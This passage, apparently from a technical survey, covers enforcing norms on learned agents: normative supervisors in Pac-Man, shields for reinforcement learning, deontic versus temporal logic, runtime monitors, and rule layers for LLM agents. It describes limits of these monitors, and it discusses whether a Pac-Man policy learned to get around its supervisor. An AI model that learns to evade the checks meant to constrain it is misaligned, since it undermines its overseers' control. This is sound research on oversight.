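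Switching from vegan to vegetarian rules required no retraining. In the thesis, Neufeld made the switch in two ways, by deleting the rules that make the orange ghost count as a ghost and by adding an explicit permission to eat it, and both gave the same results.

The larger batches also corrected an earlier result. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) reported full compliance for the hungry policy under the vegan norm, based on 100 games. Over 1,000 games, with a policy that had trained for longer, the agent ate about 43 ghosts under the same norm, or one every twenty or so games, a rate that a small test can miss.

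### Violations the supervisor could not prevent

Each time the supervisor finds no compliant move, it stores a report with the positions of all the characters and the available moves. These reports let the team reconstruct how the vegan violations happened. In all but one of the violations across 2,000 games, Pac-Man was in a corridor or a corner with a scared ghost on each side. In the other, he was in a dead end with a ghost at the entrance.

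Neufeld and colleagues proved that these are the only two positions in this maze where the vegan norm leaves Pac-Man no compliant move. If Pac-Man has one way out, one adjacent ghost is enough to trap it, because the ghost may enter Pac-Man's cell even if Pac-Man stays put. Two ghosts can block two ways out, but not three or four.

Pac-Man still ate ghosts, although the supervisor behaved as proved. Like Winfield's consequence engine, the supervisor checks only one move at a time, so it cannot avoid positions where every move is bad.

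A different kind of failure appeared in an early batch of 100 vegetarian games. Pac-Man ate one blue ghost even though it had a compliant move. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a power pellet's cell at the same time. The game moves Pac-Man, then turns the ghosts scared, then resolves collisions. The ghost was not scared when the supervisor checked the move, so no ban applied, but it was scared by the time they collided.

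The error was in the transition model, whose rules for what counts as eating did not account for a ghost changing state partway through a move. The logic was sound, and the facts were correct before the move. Pac-Man is among the simplest and best-documented environments, yet the supervisors' designers did not foresee this case.

The team then marked the cells where such accidents could happen as dangerous and added norms that forbade Pac-Man to enter them when a ghost was near. In another 100 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts. But with the better-trained policy, it ate none in 1,000 games even without the extra norms. The longer training had probably taught the policy to avoid those cells. The dead end, for example, contains no food, so a good player has no reason to go there.

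Perfect compliance in that batch therefore came partly from the policy's learned behavior, which can change with further training, and partly from the rules. Neufeld and colleagues kept the extra rules as a safeguard, since they did not reduce the number of wins over 1,000 games. They also concluded that the norms should be tested with a badly trained policy too, because it gets into situations that a good one avoids.

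### When obeying the rules loses the game

Pac-Man can eat ghosts only when they are scared, so the team wrote a "cautious" set of norms that forbids it to enter the cells with power pellets, which scare the ghosts. Pac-Man can win without power pellets. With these norms, it ate no ghosts in 1,000 games, but its win rate fell from 90.7% to 13.9%, and its average score was 28.

This happened partly because the forbidden cells acted as extra walls, creating new dead ends where ghosts could trap Pac-Man. The norm also took precedence when eating the power pellet would have saved Pac-Man, so it died.

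The other reason was that the policy had learned to play without these norms, so it did not account for the forbidden cells. If its best move led into one, the supervisor removed that move and the policy took its next choice, which was sometimes to stop. The situation was much the same at the following step, so the policy stopped again, and this could continue until a ghost arrived.

An "over-cautious" version banned Pac-Man from whole regions around the power pellets. Some of the food was inside these regions, so Pac-Man could not win and lost every game. This is the correct result for a supervisor that puts norms first, but the design gives little warning of it. The logic does not distinguish a norm that lowers the score by a few points from one that makes the task impossible.

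The size of the maze matters too. Neufeld also tested the vegan norm in a miniature maze with a single ghost. Pac-Man ate no ghosts, but its win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6% and its average score from 442 to 25. A small maze has few safe cells, so losing even one option often gets Pac-Man killed.

The thesis gives a more practical example of the same weakness. A self-driving car plans a route, and its supervisor stops it at a private road that it may not use. If the planner had taken the rule into account, it would have chosen a different route. If the road leading there is one-way, the supervisor must choose between letting the car trespass and letting it reverse illegally.

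### A permission that starts with a violation

Two more sets of norms tested permissions that take effect during a game. Under "all-or-nothing" rules, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but once it has eaten one, it may eat as many as it likes. The supervisor records the first violation as a permanent fact, and the defeater violated ⇝ O(eat) then cancels the ban. Under "switch" rules, once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, it may eat only ghosts of that colour.

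Over 1,000 games with the all-or-nothing norms, Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts, 55 in violation of the norms and 42 legally. With the switch norms, it ate 68 ghosts and committed 57 violations.

Neufeld and colleagues noted that violations were more frequent than under the plain vegan norm. They think the permission let Pac-Man collect more points after a violation, and that these rewards led it to learn to enter more positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable. If so, the policy would be learning to get around the supervisor, which would be worrying.

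The counts only weakly support this explanation. Under the plain vegan norm, Pac-Man ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, each of them a violation, and a difference between 43 and 55 could easily be chance. The explanation also holds only if the policy kept learning while these norms were in force, since a fixed policy cannot respond to rewards. The counts do show that a badly chosen exception can more than double the number of ghosts eaten even when the supervisor makes no mistakes. The team concluded that the reasoner should also be used in training, as it is in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*.

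### The same game in answer set programming

Defeasible deontic logic is one of several ways to reason about norms that may conflict. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) rebuilt the supervisor with answer set programming. In this kind of logic programming, a solver searches for answer sets, which are sets of statements that satisfy all the rules of a program.

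The program has the solver generate candidate answer sets, each specifying which actions are obligatory, which are forbidden and which the agent takes. Hard constraints then eliminate the incoherent candidates, such as those in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent does not take an obligatory action. The norms are weak constraints, which an answer set may break for a penalty. Each has a weight and a level, and the solver first minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level, then at the next level down, and so on.

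This lets rule authors state directly how much each norm matters. If a child needs to go to hospital, the duty to help goes on a higher level than a promise to meet a friend for dinner, and no number of such promises can outweigh it. If three minor duties together should matter as much as one major duty, all four go on the same level, with a weight of 1 for each minor duty and 3 for the major one. The lesser-evil score can express such priorities only through duplicate rules.

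The encoding used by Hatschka and colleagues also distinguishes contrary-to-duty obligations from exceptions, and it handles a standard test case correctly. In that case, a holiday cottage must not have a fence, but if it does have one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea, however, may have a fence. The rule about white fences is a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies when the prohibition has been violated. The rule about the sea is an exception to the prohibition, so a fence there violates nothing and can be any colour.

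They ran their supervisor on Pac-Man for 1,000 games per set of norms, using the same framework as the original. Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man ate about 31 ghosts, compared with 43 for the SPINdle version, and won 91.2% of games instead of 90.7%. Both differences are small enough to be luck. The difference in average running time is clearer, at 6.7 seconds compared with 10.1 for the SPINdle version.

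Hatschka and colleagues also report an advantage under the vegetarian norm, with 0.001 blue ghosts eaten per game against 0.01 for the SPINdle supervisor. But the 0.01 represents a single ghost, the one that turned scared mid-move, in the early batch of 100 games. In its own batch of 1,000 games, the SPINdle supervisor let no blue ghosts be eaten. The two approaches are therefore about equal on compliance, which makes sense because both check one move at a time against much the same cautious prediction.

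A more complicated set of norms, "weak vegan", tested the priorities. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating any ghost. The ban on eating the blue ghost has the highest priority level. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate about 2 blue and 43 orange ghosts and won 89.9% of the games, with no increase in running time.

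The answer-set version is somewhat less transparent than the SPINdle version. Its working program directly forbids moves towards scared ghosts, with one weak constraint per arrangement of positions, and does not represent the act of eating a ghost. Even a simple norm can require many such constraints, and a reader has to work out that together they mean "do not eat ghosts". The SPINdle version keeps the abstract norm and derives the ban on each move from it, so a reader can see in its log why a move was forbidden.

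*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) also uses weighted norms, and the agent chooses the action with the smallest total weight of violations. The norms that apply depend on what the agents believe, so the logic includes the agent's uncertain knowledge, whereas the Pac-Man supervisors take their facts as given.

Neither Pac-Man supervisor copes well with obligations to maintain a condition. Hatschka and colleagues give the example of an obligation to keep a child dry. Meeting it requires not only refraining from splashing the child but also keeping the child indoors when it is about to rain, which means acting before any single step looks like a violation. They suggest extending the programs with temporal logic to handle such norms.

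## Shields that look ahead to unavoidable violations

The normative supervisor let Pac-Man enter states that made a later violation unavoidable, because the steps that led there broke no rule. A shield blocks such steps, using an algorithm that identifies these states from a model of the environment.

### A car that brakes too late

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall, and the rule is that its distance from the wall must never reach 0. At each step, the car can raise its speed by 1, lower it by 1 or keep it the same, and it then moves forward by its new speed. It is now at distance 6 with a speed of 2.

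The policy proposes to accelerate, which would raise the speed to 3 and bring the car to distance 3. A one-step check allows the move because the distance is still above 0, but the car could then no longer avoid reaching distance 0. Even if it braked as hard as it could, it would go to distance 1 at speed 2 and then to distance 0 at speed 1.

The algorithm finds such states by working backwards from the violations:

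1. It removes every state at distance 0 or less.
2. It removes every state in which all three actions lead to a removed state. Distance 1 at speed 2 goes in this round, because even braking takes the car to distance 0.
3. It repeats the check with the larger set of removed states. Distance 3 at speed 3 now goes too, because braking leads to distance 1 at speed 2, and the other actions hit the wall at once.
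4. It stops when a round removes nothing.

In this example, a formula gives the same answer. A car at speed v that brakes fully still travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2, so it is safe only if its distance is greater than that. At speed 3 it needs a distance of more than 3, so the shield blocks the acceleration. The policy can still choose freely between keeping the car's speed, which leads to distance 4 at speed 2, and braking, which leads to distance 5 at speed 1.

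According to the survey by Könighofer and colleagues, runtime enforcement for ordinary software usually steps in only when a system is about to break its specification. That is often too late for a moving car to avoid the violation.

### How an algorithm computes a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a general method for learned policies. The rule must be a safety property written in temporal logic. A liveness property such as "the borrower eventually returns the book" needs a different kind of shield because there is no specific moment at which it is violated.

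The algorithm translates the rule into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. The automaton reads what happens at each step and enters an error state as soon as something breaks the rule. Its states keep track of relevant earlier events, which is necessary for checking a rule like "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds".

A second automaton is an abstraction of the environment that leaves out details irrelevant to the rule. It has to include everything the real environment might do, but it doesn't need probabilities.

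The algorithm then combines the two automata into a game between the agent and the environment. Each state of the game pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the environment automaton. At every turn, the environment produces an observation and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if the rule automaton ever reaches its error state.

The algorithm works backwards, as in the car example, to find the winning region, the set of game states from which the agent can avoid the error forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game inside this region.

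Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each position for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain away in the three seconds the valve must stay closed. The algorithm derived both limits from the rules and the model.

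### What the shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that these shields are correct, meaning that if the environment's behavior fits the abstraction, the shielded agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one allowed action. This holds during and after training, for any learning algorithm.

They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

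The proof of correctness relies on counting the game as won by the agent if the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. Some such convention is necessary, because no strategy can cover behaviour that the model excludes, but it means that the guarantee ends the first time this happens. In the car example, the shield lets the car get as close as distance 2 at speed 2, where it must brake immediately. If a wet road keeps its speed at 2 for one more step, the car hits the wall.

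The team tested shields on simulated robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. Computing the shield took two seconds or less in every case except *Seaquest*, for which they give no figure. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the agent controls a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out. The policy saw only images of the screen, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, so its inputs were free of errors, as they were for the Pac-Man supervisors.

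### Shielding before or after the choice

Alshiekh and colleagues built "preemptive" shields, which act before the policy chooses an action, and "post-posed" shields, which correct the policy's choice. Researchers now usually call them pre-shields and post-shields. A pre-shield works only with a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions, while a post-shield works with any policy, including one that is already trained.

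The policy can rank actions for a post-shield, which takes the first safe one. This helps the shield find a replacement that suits the task. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only a version with three ranked actions and no penalties found the best path.

Post-shields also complicate training, because when the shield replaces an unsafe action, the reward comes from the replacement rather than the action the policy proposed. The learner can credit this reward to the unsafe proposal, but then the policy does not learn to stop making such proposals. It can instead penalize the proposal, but this does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

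### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield blocks every action that could make a violation unavoidable, even if the probability is tiny. On a slippery floor, that may rule out most actions. Probabilistic shields instead use the transition probabilities of an MDP to calculate how risky each action is:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and r(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from s′. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones.

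*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents the current software for this. The only available tool they know of that computes shields for probabilistic environments is their own program, Tempest. Their new library, TempestPy, connects Tempest to the Python packages that most researchers use for training. It also writes the environment model automatically for a set of small grid worlds. For other environments, someone has to build the model by hand, which they call "a formidable challenge".

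They trained policies in two of these grid worlds, with five runs per setting. In the first, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and has a 10% chance of sliding north or south. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded policies soon earned high rewards and touched the lava only a few times. The unshielded policy eventually earned reasonable rewards but fell into the lava throughout training. In the second world, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shield used a threshold of 0 and assumed the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded policy quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture.

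A threshold of 1% does not guarantee that the agent will break the rule in at most 1% of runs. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-step example. At each of the first two steps, the agent can choose either a harmless action or one that adds a 10% risk of disaster. The last step carries an unavoidable 10% risk.

Suppose the threshold is 20%. At the first step, the risky action has a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19% if the agent acts safely at the second step, so the shield allows it. The risky action at the second step also has a risk of 19%, so the shield allows it too. But an agent that takes both risky actions ends in disaster in 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of runs. This happens because each check calculates the risk as if the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, but nothing requires the agent to do so.

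A shield could keep track of the risks already taken, but Heck and colleagues proved that this cannot fully solve the problem. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe button and a button that causes disaster, and the overall risk must not exceed 50%. A policy that presses the bad button in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that presses it in both always causes disaster. When the agent is in the left room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right one. If the shield allows the bad button in both rooms, the risk can exceed the limit, and if it blocks the button in either room, it interferes with a policy that met the limit. No shield can therefore guarantee a risk limit between 0 and 1 in every MDP without interfering with some compliant policies. Classical shields avoid this dilemma because their limit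 is 0.

Heck and colleagues offer three compromises:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted safely on every path it did not take. It allows the bad button in both rooms, so it can exceed the limit.
- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths. It always keeps to the limit, but in the team's experiments it allowed no more than a classical shield.
- A saturated shield fixes in advance which risks it will allow, such as the bad button in the left room only, and allows as many as the limit permits.

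No known algorithm computes a saturated shield directly, but a shield can approach saturation over repeated episodes. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds the choices that the policy tried to make, as long as the worst-case total stays within the limit. In the experiments, these shields kept their guarantee and were much more permissive than the alternatives, although they can need a large record of past choices. Updating the shield in the middle of an episode can break the limit, even if each successive version is safe.

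### Computing the shield while the agent runs

The methods so far analyse every state in advance. This quickly becomes impractical because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model. TempestPy, for example, still has to list every state individually, which restricts it to small environments.

In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) proposed computing the shield during the run, and only for the states the agent is about to reach. They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake moves along corridors and chooses a direction at crossings. While the agent's snake travels down a corridor, the program calculates the risk of each direction at the next crossing, accounting for everything the other snake might do in the meantime.

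The shield looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, partly to save time and partly because, over an unlimited future, modelling errors accumulate and the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does. It also uses a relative threshold, allowing an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action. If δ is 0.5 and the safest action has a 2% risk, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 4%. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a move.

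An extended version of the study, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), reports the computing times. Looking up to 17 steps ahead never took more than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average and about 3 seconds at worst, and looking close to 30 steps ahead took more than 10 seconds on average. An earlier team needed about six hours to compute a shield in advance for a similar game, looking only 10 steps ahead. The agent won 96 of 100 games with a 15-step shield, while an agent trained without a shield won 54.

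The method has no upper limit on computing time, so it suits only machines that can safely wait for an answer. It also has a milder form of the supervisor's problem, because the agent can still enter a state that leads to an unavoidable violation after the last step the program examines.

The extended study also tested trained policies without a shield. In most of the experiments with neural networks, policies trained with a shield behaved less safely than those trained without one, even when the shield had penalised the policy for each blocked action.

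All these shields rely on a supplied model. Some recent methods instead estimate the transition probabilities from experience, including those in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt and Galesloot, 2026) and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Probabilistic logic shields need no complete model, but they typically look only one or a few steps ahead (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*).

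### What shielding costs

An agent that never moves satisfies many safety properties, so a shield can keep its guarantee while the agent fails at its task. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) measures this problem in small grid worlds. The team trained an agent to reach a goal and then, in separate tests, either put obstacles across its learned route or closed a gate on the route until the third time step.

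Without a shield, the agent ran into the obstacles and the gate. With a basic shield that replaced any unsafe action with "stop", the agent stopped at the obstacles and stayed there because its policy kept outputting the same blocked move, much as happened to Pac-Man under the cautious norms.

When the team's own shield finds the policy's plan unsafe, it simulates a few steps ahead and picks the safe action that seems best for the task. The table compares the methods' average results over several starting positions. A path length of 1 is the shortest possible.

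| Method | Path length, obstacles | Seconds per step | Path length, gate | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining in the new world | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.35 | 0.73 |
| Basic shield ("stop") | never arrives | – | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 0 | never arrives | – | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 1 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 2 | 1.05 | 1.76 | 1.05 | 0.97 |

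With one more step of lookahead, an agent that had never reached its destination took a nearly optimal path. In the test with obstacles, the extra step of lookahead also made each of the agent's steps about 60% slower than the retrained agent's. The basic shield did best at the gate only because the gate happened to open soon. If it had stayed closed longer, the agent would have kept waiting instead of going around. The tests used grids of at most 49 cells with few moving parts. Jin and colleagues note that with a freely moving obstacle, a cautious three-step prediction could rule out up to 25 cells.

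In Snake and on the slippery tiles, the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded ones, because breaking the rule also meant losing the game or the reward. A shield is likely to reduce reward more when the rule conflicts with the task, as the ban on eating ghosts does.

### Whether temporal logic can express norms

The rules in these experiments are mostly about collisions, lava and water levels. Using shields for legal or moral norms requires translating those norms into temporal logic, and logicians disagree about whether that is possible.

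Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that it may not be. Governatori, who also worked on the Pac-Man supervisor, bases the argument on a fictional privacy act with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it makes up for the violation.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

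Suppose a company with no court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it makes up for collecting it. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal, and nothing makes up for that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all of them agreed.

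The natural translation into temporal logic gives a different answer. If "obligatory" becomes "always", then "permitted", which means "not obligatory not to", becomes "not always not", or "eventually". The first two sections then mean that without a court order, the company either never collects personal information or collects it and later destroys it. The third means that if the company never collects personal information, it never collects medical information, and that if it eventually collects personal information, it eventually collects medical information. The company's conduct satisfies these formulas, so it counts as compliant, because the translation replaces permission to collect personal information with actually collecting it.

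Alechina and Dastani (2016) reply in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* that this shows only that one translation fails, "as could be expected". A formula can describe the compliant behaviour without imitating the words "obligatory" and "permitted". For the third section, □(medical → court order) is enough. It means that the company collects medical information only when it has a court order, so the company breaks the rule as soon as it collects the data without one.

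Governatori had already conceded that the paradox affects only a particular formalisation, but considered it useless to avoid the paradox by choosing a different one. To write the new formula, a person must first work out that permission to collect medical information depends on a court order. That person has then already done all the normative reasoning, and the temporal logic only records the result.

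### Compiling norms into forbidden states

*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) proved part of Governatori's case and then automated the step he thought people would have to do.

They first showed that no formula of linear temporal logic, the standard logic for shields, can represent an obligation. Suppose a formula were true of exactly those sequences of events that comply with the obligation. Its negation would then mean "this is not obligatory", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every sequence complies with it, and the negation would be true of every sequence. The formula and its negation would then both be true of any sequence that complies with the obligation, which is a contradiction.

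They therefore described compliant behaviour, as Alechina and Dastani had done. For a single obligation O(p | q), the formula is □(q → p). For a set of norms, an algorithm runs a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic on every possible combination of facts. If the prover derives an obligation that the facts do not fulfil, the algorithm marks the combination as bad. The final formula forbids the agent from ever entering a bad state, and a shield can enforce it.

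This handles exceptions, priorities between norms and constitutive rules, because the prover resolves them before the temporal logic is applied. The drawback is that the number of combinations doubles with each additional fact, so 20 facts give more than a million. But the algorithm has to run only once, before training.

Norms about actions are harder to handle because the formula can refer only to states. It has to describe each action by the change the action causes, and different actions can cause the same change. One test used the merchant game, with norms that allow the merchant to take wood from only one tree. The formula described cutting down a tree as being at a tree and then, one step later, at a pile of wood. This formula also stops a merchant who already carries wood from walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell with wood on the ground.

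Contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties triggered by violating another norm, caused the most serious trouble. Neufeld and colleagues considered two meanings of compliance. Full compliance means never violating any norm. The duty to kill gently then adds nothing to the formula, because an agent that never kills never triggers it. Weak compliance accepts a violation if the agent then fulfils the duty that the violation triggers. The original ban then usually adds nothing, and the agent may kill repeatedly as long as it kills gently. Weak compliance is unsuitable for murder but suits the privacy act, where destroying the data remedies the violation.

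The merchant example shows both problems. The merchant must avoid dangerous areas and must hand over its goods if it enters one. Under full compliance, it could not leave home, because the only way out led through a dangerous area. Under weak compliance, its best route went through both dangerous areas, including the one it could have avoided. The supervisor with the theorem prover produced the intended behaviour. The team worked out the merchant's routes under the formulas by hand, because the shielding tool was still under development.

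Looking further ahead would not solve this. The formula divides courses of action into compliant and non-compliant ones, but a contrary-to-duty norm requires at least three grades: no violation, a violation followed by amends, and a violation without amends. The duty to make amends also begins only after a violation, when a classical shield for the original ban can no longer guide the agent, because a broken safety property stays broken and no action leads back to the winning region.

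Neufeld and colleagues suggest training a policy with several objectives, so that it aims for full compliance where possible and accepts weak compliance only where full compliance is unlikely.

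## What blocking an action can and cannot do for obligations

A shield or governor enforces a rule by blocking actions. This works well for prohibitions, because an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. A duty to act is harder to enforce, since the agent may do nothing even if the rule layer blocks every action except the required one.

### Safety, liveness and the power to halt

Computer security researchers studied this difference long before anyone put a shield on a learned policy. They treat a run of a program as a finite or infinite sequence of actions, and a property as a test that each run either passes or fails. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, define the two basic kinds of property as follows:

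- A safety property is one where every violating run has a finite opening part that no continuation can repair. "Never delete a customer's record" is an example.
- A liveness property is one where every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. "Eventually answer the letter" is an example, because however long the letter has waited, the answer could still come next.

Every other property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

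Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can only halt it. Many firewalls and operating-system checks work this way. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances, so it has to evaluate each run on its own. It has to halt an unacceptable partial run even if a later step could repair it, because the program might stop before that step. It also has to reject every bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that any property meeting these three conditions is a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties.

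Schneider illustrates the limit with a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver the service. But the seller can still do nothing and keep the money, so no halting monitor can guarantee that service follows payment.

Many shields let the program try another step after a blocked one, but this does not enlarge the class of enforceable properties. A monitor that also has a model of the program might enforce more properties, but Schneider left open how many more.

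Prohibitions are also easier to combine than obligations. Several halting monitors running on the same program together enforce all their rules, because stopping a run never violates a safety property. With obligations, one rule may block an action that another requires.

### What a monitor gains by editing actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied a stronger kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. It can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them all once the series satisfies the rule. Databases treat transactions in much the same way.

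A rule might require a program that does anything to eventually perform an audit. This is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce it. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back the program's actions until the program performs the audit, then releasing them all. If the audit never comes, none of the actions take effect. Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method can enforce every safety property and some liveness properties.

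The monitor in this example blocks the program's other actions until it performs an audit, but does not make it perform one. The monitor can also release the actions it has held back only when no obligation is outstanding. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. If it always opens the next file before closing the last one, some file is always still open, so the monitor can never release those actions.

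A monitor cannot hold back some actions. For example, it cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. *Edit Automata* (2003), an earlier report by the same team, shows that even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties if the monitor must pass on each acceptable action before the program chooses the next, and the program could attempt any sequence of actions. Interactive programs usually require the monitor to pass on each action first because they need its result before choosing another.

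A monitor can help more directly by inserting actions. In the report's example, passengers on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. When someone boards without having shown a ticket, the monitor inserts the action of showing it to the driver. If the passenger shows it again later, no harm is done. The monitor can perform the duty itself only if it has whatever the action requires, such as a password or secret key.

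### One duty in several forms

Consider the duty "after installing software, notify the security officer".

An obligation to send a notice after installing software, with no deadline, is a liveness property, □(install → ◇notify). The agent could always send the notice next, so there is never a point at which a halting monitor should stop it. An edit automaton could hold back the installation until the agent writes the notice, but this doesn't work if the agent has to use the software before writing it.

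Now suppose the notice must be one of the agent's next three actions. If the agent does two other things first, a halting monitor can block everything except the notice. Any third action must then be the notice, but the agent may stop after the second and leave the officer uninformed. Whether this counts as compliance depends on the rule's wording. Schneider accepts stopping as a way to respect a limit counted in steps. *Edit Automata* instead considers a rule that a program must release a resource, and must do so within ten steps. A program that stops after eight steps without releasing the resource breaks this rule, so the rule is partly a liveness property and halting cannot enforce it.

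If the limit is three minutes instead of three steps, halting fails under either reading because the clock keeps running. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking logins while it counts the ticks. It cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request". After three ticks without a delivery, the system still complies, but the fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot block that tick. It can only report the violation. The delivery rule is a safety property by the usual definition, so not every safety property is enforceable.

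Lastly, suppose the layer can send the notice itself. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) notes that a rule of the form "whenever A happens, B must happen" is enforceable only if the enforcer can suppress A or cause B. The paper's enforcer keeps a queue of pending obligations with deadlines. It removes an obligation when the required event happens, and if a deadline is about to pass, it causes the event itself. If the agent installs software at 14:00 and must send the notice within 30 minutes, the layer sends it just before 14:30 if the agent hasn't.

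The method needs a finite deadline, because without one the layer never has to act. This restriction is small, since meeting any deadline also fulfils the open-ended duty. The layer must also be fast enough. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), by the same team, requires the time between clock ticks to exceed the worst-case time the system and the enforcer need to communicate and react. The 2024 tool enforced data-protection rules in real time, including a duty to delete a user's data within 30 days of a request. The 2025 version can handle between 1,000 and 10,000 events per second.

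The forms also fail differently if the notification service is down:

| Form of the duty | Who can enforce it | Result if the service is down |
|---|---|---|
| Notify eventually | An edit automaton, if it can hold back the installation | The installation never takes effect; without the automaton, the duty stays open forever |
| Notify within three steps | A halting monitor, if stopping counts as compliance | The agent stops, with the software installed and the officer uninformed |
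| Notify within 30 minutes | No halting monitor | The deadline passes, and the monitor can report it |
| The layer notifies within 30 minutes | The layer | The layer sends the notice on time, but it does not arrive |
| Install only after the officer's system acknowledges a notice | A halting monitor | The agent cannot install the software |

When the layer sends the notice, the guarantee depends on what the event "notify" means. In *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, Hublet, Basin and colleagues (2025) stress that developers must ensure that a system's actions report the right events. If "notify" means that the layer has handed a message to the mail server, the log will show compliance even if the message never arrives. If it means that the officer's system has confirmed receipt, the log will be accurate, but the layer can only observe this event, so the rule is enforceable only if the layer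 can block the installation.

The last row of the table does this by turning the duty into a prohibition. Some recent designs for language-model agents do the same. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) writes its "obligations" as preconditions, such as approval before any destructive action. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) describes a gate that stops an agent from finalising its work until the agent has met all active mandatory obligations.

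The conversion has drawbacks, because the officer now hears about a planned installation that may never happen, and an agent at the gate may never finish. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore keeps obligations and prohibitions separate. If someone approves action A and rejects action B, the agent has a duty to complete A within a set period and a duty not to do B, so an agent that does nothing fulfils only the second duty.

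### Permissions that carry duties

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notification duty to illustrate AgenticRei, a rule layer for agents driven by large language models. AgenticRei intercepts each tool call or message to another agent and identifies the actor, the action and what the action affects. A reasoning engine outside the language model then permits or prohibits the action. The layer blocks the action if no rule permits it or if an error occurs during the check.

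A permission can carry an obligation. When the layer permits an installation, it registers a duty to notify the security officer, sets a deadline, and includes the duty in the result it returns to the agent. If the agent misses the deadline, the layer triggers an escalation procedure.

The most complete example is a policy for a payments agent:

1. The agent must not make high-value payments on its own.
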